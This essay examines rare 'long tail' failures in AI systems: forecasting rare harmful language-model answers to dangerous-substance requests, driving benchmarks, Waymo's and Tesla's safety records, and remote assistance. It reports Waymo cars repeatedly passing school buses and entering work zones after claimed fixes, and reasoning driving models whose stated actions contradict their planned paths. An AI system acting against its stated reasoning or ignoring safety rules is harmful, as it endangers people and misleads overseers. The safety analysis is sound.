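Developers typically test a language model on hundreds or thousands of queries before release, and users then send it billions a day. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to use the small test to predict what would happen at the larger scale.

Their method exploits the fact that a model may answer the same query differently each time. A query that produced a harmless answer in testing may still have a small probability p of producing a harmful one. The researchers measured p for each test query and converted it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, says that under fairly general conditions the highest scores follow one of three patterns. They assumed the one called Gumbel, for which

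ln P(score > ψ) ≈ aψ + b

when ψ is large, with a negative. They fitted this straight line to the ten highest scores in the test and extended it. If Q(n) is the value of p that one query in n exceeds, the line implies that −ln Q(n) falls as a power of n.

For example, suppose Q is one in a million for n = 100 and one in 10,000 for n = 1,000. Its base-10 logarithm has shrunk in magnitude by a third, from −6 to −4, and should shrink by another third with each further tenfold increase in n. Q would then be about one in 460 at 10,000 queries and one in 60 at 100,000.

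Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a bell curve fitted to all the scores. Like the curve for Amazon's book sales, the bell curve was fitted mainly to common items and misjudged the rare ones. The difference between the methods was larger when they forecast how often queries would cross a danger threshold that none had crossed in the test. The bell curve was then wrong by a factor of several thousand on average, and their method by a factor of six or seven.

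The overall risk can be high even when no single query is very dangerous. If 500,000 queries each have a one-in-100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 99.3%.

These results show that a failure too rare to appear in a test can still be predictable. But someone must first name the behaviour to look for, so the method cannot forecast a surprise in Koopman's sense. The experiments also relied on the assumptions that later queries would resemble the test queries and that attackers would not adapt, and they extrapolated at most a thousandfold.

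### Whether larger general models shrink the tail

Larger models trained on more varied data might handle rare situations without being trained on them specifically. The best evidence on general AI systems is mixed. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks. They ran each task five times, reworded the instructions and made the software tools fail at random. Reliability improved much less than accuracy. It rose moderately on the customer-service tasks and hardly at all on the assistant tasks.

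Most models handled broken tools well but were more easily disrupted by changes in wording. The newest models broke fewer rules, while larger models were often less consistent from one run to the next. With only 191 tasks, the study could not measure failures that occur once in 10,000 attempts, so it is better evidence about everyday reliability than about the tail.

Driving has more direct tests, including one built by Waymo. Xu and colleagues searched Waymo's logs and found difficult situations in about one mile in 3,000. They released 4,021 clips of such situations as a benchmark called WOD-E2E. A model sees camera images from a clip and proposes a path for the next five seconds. Human raters have already given three possible paths each a score out of ten, deducting two points for a major fault, such as a safety violation, and one for a minor fault, such as needless braking. If the model's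 path closely matches a rated path, the model receives that path's score. The score falls as the two paths diverge, but never below 4.

Of the entries that Xu and colleagues described, the best scored 7.99 and the weakest 7.54. The best one used a language model that reasons in words before choosing a path, but another such model scored only 7.56. Training a simple Waymo model on the benchmark's own clips raised its score only from 7.14 to 7.22. *Action Emergence from Streaming Intent* (2026) later reported 7.96 on the validation clips, compared with 7.91 for the best earlier system. This is the kind of benchmark that the 2021 paper called for, and progress on it has been slow. But it has no matching score for ordinary driving, so it cannot show how much worse the models perform in the tail. It also does not simulate what happens after a model chooses a path.

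*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026), a simulator benchmark, fills both gaps. It contains 17 kinds of scenario that were absent from the training data and pairs them with familiar routes. Seven recent models often relied on shortcuts learned in training and had no safe fallback when those failed. *BLUE* (2026), a newer model that makes more use of language, raised the success rate on unfamiliar routes from 55% to 59%. A program with access to the simulator's hidden information succeeded on 95%, so nearly all the routes were passable.

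Training on more data from rare events also helps. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which adding rare scenarios improved driving more than adding random ones. *OpenLongTail* (2026) turned ordinary single-camera videos of rare events into synthetic training data, and the resulting driving model handled such events significantly better in a simulator. Both results support the 2021 proposal to seek out unusual data, and suggest that petabytes of mostly ordinary driving were a poor test of how much data can help.

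The clearest sign that general models help comes from a German study. For *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026) recorded a thousand unusual scenes, including accidents, roadworks and bad weather. On their scale, scores of 3 to 5 correspond to ignoring an instruction or driving at the wrong speed. Three driving models that do not reason in words averaged 2.74 to 3.52. Of four that do, three averaged 3.91 to 5.06 and the other averaged 3.13. Three general-purpose language models with no special training in driving averaged 3.57 to 4.18, better than all the non-reasoning driving models.

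However, in 50% to 97% of scenes, depending on the model, at least one stated action did not match the planned path. For example, the stated action might be to slow down for a closed lane, while the planned path kept the same speed. Alpamayo 2, which drove best, had a path that matched all its stated actions in only 14% of scenes. When Wagner and colleagues converted the stated actions directly into a path, the driving usually improved.

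## 2025 and 2026: Waymo and Tesla meet rare situations at scale

Someone who drives 10,000 miles a year would meet a one-in-a-million-mile event about once a century. Waymo has reported driving more than 4 million miles a week with nobody at the wheel, so its fleet meets such an event about four times a week. If Waymo's cars faced the same 100,000 kinds of surprise as Koopman's second imaginary car, the fleet would still meet about four surprises a week, but it would meet any particular kind only about once every 480 years, so nearly all of the surprises would be new.

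### Waymo's methods

Waymo described its approach in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026). Its cars combine cameras, lidar and radar. Cameras can read signs and the colours of traffic lights, lidar measures shapes by laser, and radar tracks speed and works through heavy rain, fog and dust. The cars also carry detailed maps, so the onboard computer can focus on whatever is new, such as a detour or a temporary stop sign.

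Driving software used to consist of many small models, such as one to detect pedestrians and another to track cars. Waymo has moved to fewer, larger models trained on more data. It avoids relying on a single network that turns camera images directly into steering, because engineers would struggle to tell why such a network made a decision. A separate system checks every path the main one proposes and blocks any that exceed physical limits, break traffic laws or risk a collision. For scenes that need interpretation, such as a police officer directing traffic by hand after a crash, Waymo uses vision-language models, which process images and text together.

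Waymo practises for rare events mostly in simulation. Other vehicles in its simulator react to what the car does, such as swerving to avoid someone cutting across three lanes, whereas traffic in a replayed recording does not. An AI system called the Critic looks for bad driving in the millions of miles that the fleet covers each week and in tens of billions of simulated miles. Waymo accepts that it cannot find every edge case on the road, and uses simulation to find some of them first. The Critic can flag only what it detects as bad driving, so crash records and outside complaints remain important.

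### The crash record

Waymo's latest comparison with human drivers covers 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo includes crashes that were not its car's fault. It takes the human crash rate from police records for the same areas, giving more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. The counts below are calculated from Waymo's published percentages. The intervals are based on a Poisson distribution of crashes, as Waymo's are, and do not account for uncertainty in the human crash rate.

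| Crashes in 271.3 million miles | Waymo | Expected of human drivers | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

Waymo does not yet compare deaths separately, because it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result. Its mileage is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but that figure holds only if there are no deaths and the car stays the same. Waymo has changed its software and hardware many times over that distance.

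The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, studied about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The researchers excluded incidents too minor for an ordinary driver to report to the police, which left 64 crashes. Per mile, Waymo had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. The results varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where Waymo had driven little.

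Waymo reports a 90% reduction in San Francisco, but its figure covers injury crashes over a longer period and adjusts for how dangerous each part of the city is. The two analyses agree closely on injuries overall. The institute also warned that the federal reporting system could not keep track of a large expansion, since companies must report their crashes but not mileage.

The comparison has limits that matter for the long tail. It leaves out freeways, where Waymo has driven relatively little, and none of the five areas gets much snow. The benefit also depends on the type of crash. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections fell by 96%, but rear-end injury crashes fell by only 48%.

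Waymo argues that its crash rate could not be so low if its cars failed to handle many of the challenges that people meet over a lifetime of driving. The argument is good where a driver's mistake would usually cause a crash, but a crash rate is a poor measure of mistakes that rarely cause one. Waymo's cars made several such mistakes in 2025 and 2026.

### The school buses

When an American school bus stops with its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended, drivers must wait. In September 2025 a Waymo car in Atlanta did not wait, and in October the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, opened an investigation. Much of the later evidence came from Austin, Texas, where the school district had put cameras on all 519 of its buses.

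School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that Waymo told the district in a letter on 5 November that software updates were in place to solve the problem. On 20 November the district's lawyer replied that five more violations had occurred since that letter. The lawyer demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the roads from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., but Waymo refused.

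Early in December, Waymo filed a voluntary recall, which here meant formally notifying the regulator of a software change it had already made. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* reported that the company had found a fault that could make a car slow down or stop for a school bus and then carry on. Waymo had updated the software on 17 November and believed that its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses. Some of the five November violations may therefore have happened before the update was complete.

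The later violations are harder to excuse. In early December Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the district's transport, offered Waymo a car park and seven buses from different manufacturers. Waymo brought two cars, and his staff spent four hours doing whatever Waymo's team asked. He told School Transportation News that another "two or three violations" followed. There was one on 12 January 2026, and the total had reached 24 by the middle of that month.

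On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether the fix had worked. It covers 2,895 vehicles, according to *NHTSA opened a recall query*, an entry in The Machine Record, a public register of robot incidents. The regulator said that most of the reported violations had happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo said the new software was fully in place. The update therefore did not end the problem, though it may still have made violations less frequent, because the later period was long and the fleet was growing. To tell whether the cars improved, investigators would need the number of violations per stopped bus encountered.

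Human drivers also pass school buses illegally, and they commit far more violations in total. Austin's cameras record a little over 7,000 a year, down from between 10,000 and 12,000 before the district began using the cameras to issue citations. That number can't be compared with Waymo's 24 without knowing how many stopped buses each group encountered. But Hafezizadeh attributed the fall to fewer repeat offenders, and Waymo did badly in that respect. Its cars all run the same software, so they can be considered one driver, and they kept passing buses illegally after several warnings.

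School buses are common, but Koopman argues in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* (2026) that an edge case is anything under-represented in the training data, regardless of how rare people think it is. That can include a common object or a new combination of familiar ones. For example, a stop sign on a fixed pole means a driver should stop and then go, while the same sign in a construction worker's hand means the driver should wait until the worker turns it round. Hendrycks and colleagues had already included the stop sign on the side of a bus among their examples in 2021. Hafezizadeh said that Waymo's cars treated a stopped bus like an ordinary stop sign, which suggests that some of them detected the signal but applied the wrong rule.

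Koopman goes too far, though, when he adds that any mistake not caused by faulty equipment is an edge case. By that definition, no driving error could count as evidence against the long-tail explanation. The school bus violations fit that explanation at first, when Waymo may have had too few relevant examples. But by December it had a list of violations, a federal investigation and seven buses to practise with, so from then on the main failure was in its process for fixing the problem.

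If fixes often fail, even Koopman's first imaginary car, with only 100 kinds of surprise, could stay dangerous for a long time. Koopman now speculates that end-to-end learning, in which one network learns the whole task of driving, makes unwanted behavior hard to remove because engineers cannot easily tell which new training examples would change it. Waymo's system is an imperfect example of end-to-end learning because it has a separate check on planned paths. That check covers traffic laws, but it can enforce the school-bus rule only if the software correctly judges that the rule applies.

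### Closed lanes and hand signals

Waymo had a similar problem with roadworks. In April and May 2026, its cars drove past ramp-closure signs and into freeway construction zones in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo then recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). Eight more incidents involving closed lanes occurred between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. In one case, a car briefly used the shoulder to try to overtake police who were holding back traffic (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

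California then banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering zones where people were working. Waymo stopped using freeways across the country and recalled its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. It had no lasting fix by the end of November, so it kept its cars off freeways as a temporary remedy. Waymo had dealt with flooded roads in much the same way earlier in the year. A company can always avoid some rare situations by not driving where they occur, but this makes its service less useful.

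The second recall, filed on the same day, concerned police directing traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that it followed a collision in which a Waymo car was following an officer's directions when something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November, before it filed the recall. Losing sight of an officer partway through their directions is a much better example of an edge case than a school bus, because each element is familiar and only the combination is unusual. In August, Waymo had cited police hand signals as a reason for using vision-language models.

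Waymo said that the freeway incidents caused no collisions or injuries, and it reported no collisions in its school-bus recall either. These incidents would have added nothing to the crash figures, even if those figures had covered freeways. A single mistake near a school bus or road crew could cause severe harm, so a few dozen violations without a collision are weak evidence that the behaviour is safe.

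### Tesla's 10 billion miles

Tesla has relied more on the volume of its driving data. Its Full Self-Driving (Supervised) software runs in customers' cars while the owner watches the road, which gives the company far more driving to learn from than any robotaxi fleet. In January 2026 its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that safe unsupervised driving would need "roughly 10 billion miles of training data", because "reality has a super long tail of complexity." He was replying to Paul Beisel, a former Apple and Rivian employee, who had called it "deeply naive" to think that rivals could catch up through simulation and limited driving on real roads.

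Musk had earlier given a figure of 6 billion miles. As Teslarati's *Tesla’s Elon Musk* explains, that was his estimate of what regulators around the world would want to see before approving self-driving cars, while the 10 billion was an estimate of how many miles the software would need in order to learn. Electrek, a news site about electric vehicles, nevertheless treated the new number as an increase in his earlier target.

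The existence of a long tail doesn't justify either number. In 10 billion miles, Koopman's first car would meet each of its 100 kinds of surprise about 100 times. His second car would meet fewer than 10% of its kinds, so even if every fix worked, it would still meet surprises at over 90% of the original rate. If surprises followed Zipf's law without limit, going from 6 to 10 billion miles would cut the remaining rate by about 23% with an exponent of 2, but by less than 5% with an exponent of 1.1. To justify a target, Tesla would have to show how quickly new kinds of problem were becoming scarcer, and Musk gave no such measurement with his number.

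Tesla's total passed 10 billion miles in May 2026. Electrek's *Tesla reaches 10 billion FSD miles* (2026) put the pace at about 29 million miles a day in late April, double that of January. All these miles were supervised. At the end of 2025, city streets accounted for just over 2.5 billion of the nearly 7 billion miles driven by then. Supervised miles can supply training examples, particularly when the owner takes over, but they are poor evidence of how the car would behave alone, because the driver prevents some of the crashes that would have revealed its faults.

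The same difficulty affects Tesla's safety comparison, which sets one major collision per 5.3 million supervised miles against one per 660,000 miles for the average American driver. Tesla also counts crashes differently from the federal data used for the average driver. Musk did not lift the supervision requirement when the total passed the threshold he had set. By then he had postponed unsupervised driving in customers' cars to the last quarter of 2026 at the earliest, and in October the target moved to mid-2027.

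Tesla's robotaxis in Austin offer a more direct test, though a small one. They had covered about 800,000 miles by February 2026 and reported 14 crashes, or one every 57,000 miles. Electrek called this about four times the human rate in similar conditions. The true ratio could be much lower, because robotaxi companies must report minor collisions that ordinary drivers would not report. The IIHS researchers reviewed earlier reports from several other companies and judged only 22% of the crashes serious enough for a person to have reported. Even so, Tesla's robotaxis have not yet shown results like Waymo's over 271 million miles.

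At its April pace, Tesla's fleet was covering about 50 times as many miles a week as Waymo's, but only Waymo was operating without drivers on a large scale. More miles alone are therefore not enough to make that possible. Waymo attributes its success partly to lidar and radar, arguing that cameras "aren't enough". The comparison cannot show whether Waymo is right, because Waymo also uses detailed maps, limits where its cars go and has people on call to help them.

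### Remote assistance

As of 2026, Koopman thinks that companies will probably not solve the long tail by training in the foreseeable future, and that they have already conceded this by hiring remote assistants. For instance, a car can send a query to an assistant when its software cannot determine whether a light is red. He considers robotaxis unviable for general use without such help, and describes the present services as hybrids of computer and human drivers.

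Waymo describes a more modest role for its remote assistants. It says its cars request additional information about their surroundings from a person in uncommon situations, and an outside audit found that this arrangement met industry standards for autonomous operation. The company also says remote assistance helped it expand safely, which is close to Koopman's position. The crash figures cover cars operating with remote assistance available, so they cannot show how well the software would handle rare situations without human help.

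For the arrangement to be safe, Koopman argues, four things have to go right:

1. The car must know when to ask. Machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations, and a car that is confidently wrong will not call anyone.
2. The assistant must understand the scene, which may mean reviewing what happened before the call. A live picture may not show that the car passed a "road closed" sign a quarter of a mile back.
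3. The assistant must have enough time and control to solve the problem. Grasping a complicated scene can take tens of seconds, and company policy may forbid moving the car from a distance.
4. The company must keep dangerous mistakes by assistants rare, through training and monitoring, because the car often cannot detect them. If an assistant mistakes a red light for a green one, the car may drive through it.

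The third condition becomes much harder to meet when many cars need help at once. Suppose each of 1,000 cars requests help once every ten hours, and each request takes a minute to answer. On average, fewer than two assistants are busy, and a staff of ten would almost always be enough. If something then makes every car request help every five minutes, the company needs 200 assistants.

On 20 December 2025, a power cut left traffic lights dark across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars stopped at intersections and blocked traffic, and the company suspended its service. Waymo later explained that its software already treated dark traffic lights as four-way stops, but that the cars sometimes requested confirmation from a person. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day, but so many requests arrived at once that some cars waited too long for an answer.

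Waymo responded by giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark intersections more decisively. Fewer requests to staff should mean shorter queues, but also fewer human checks on the cars' decisions. Koopman wants companies to plan for enough staff to handle a surge in requests, and to prepare for hurricanes and earthquakes before one happens.
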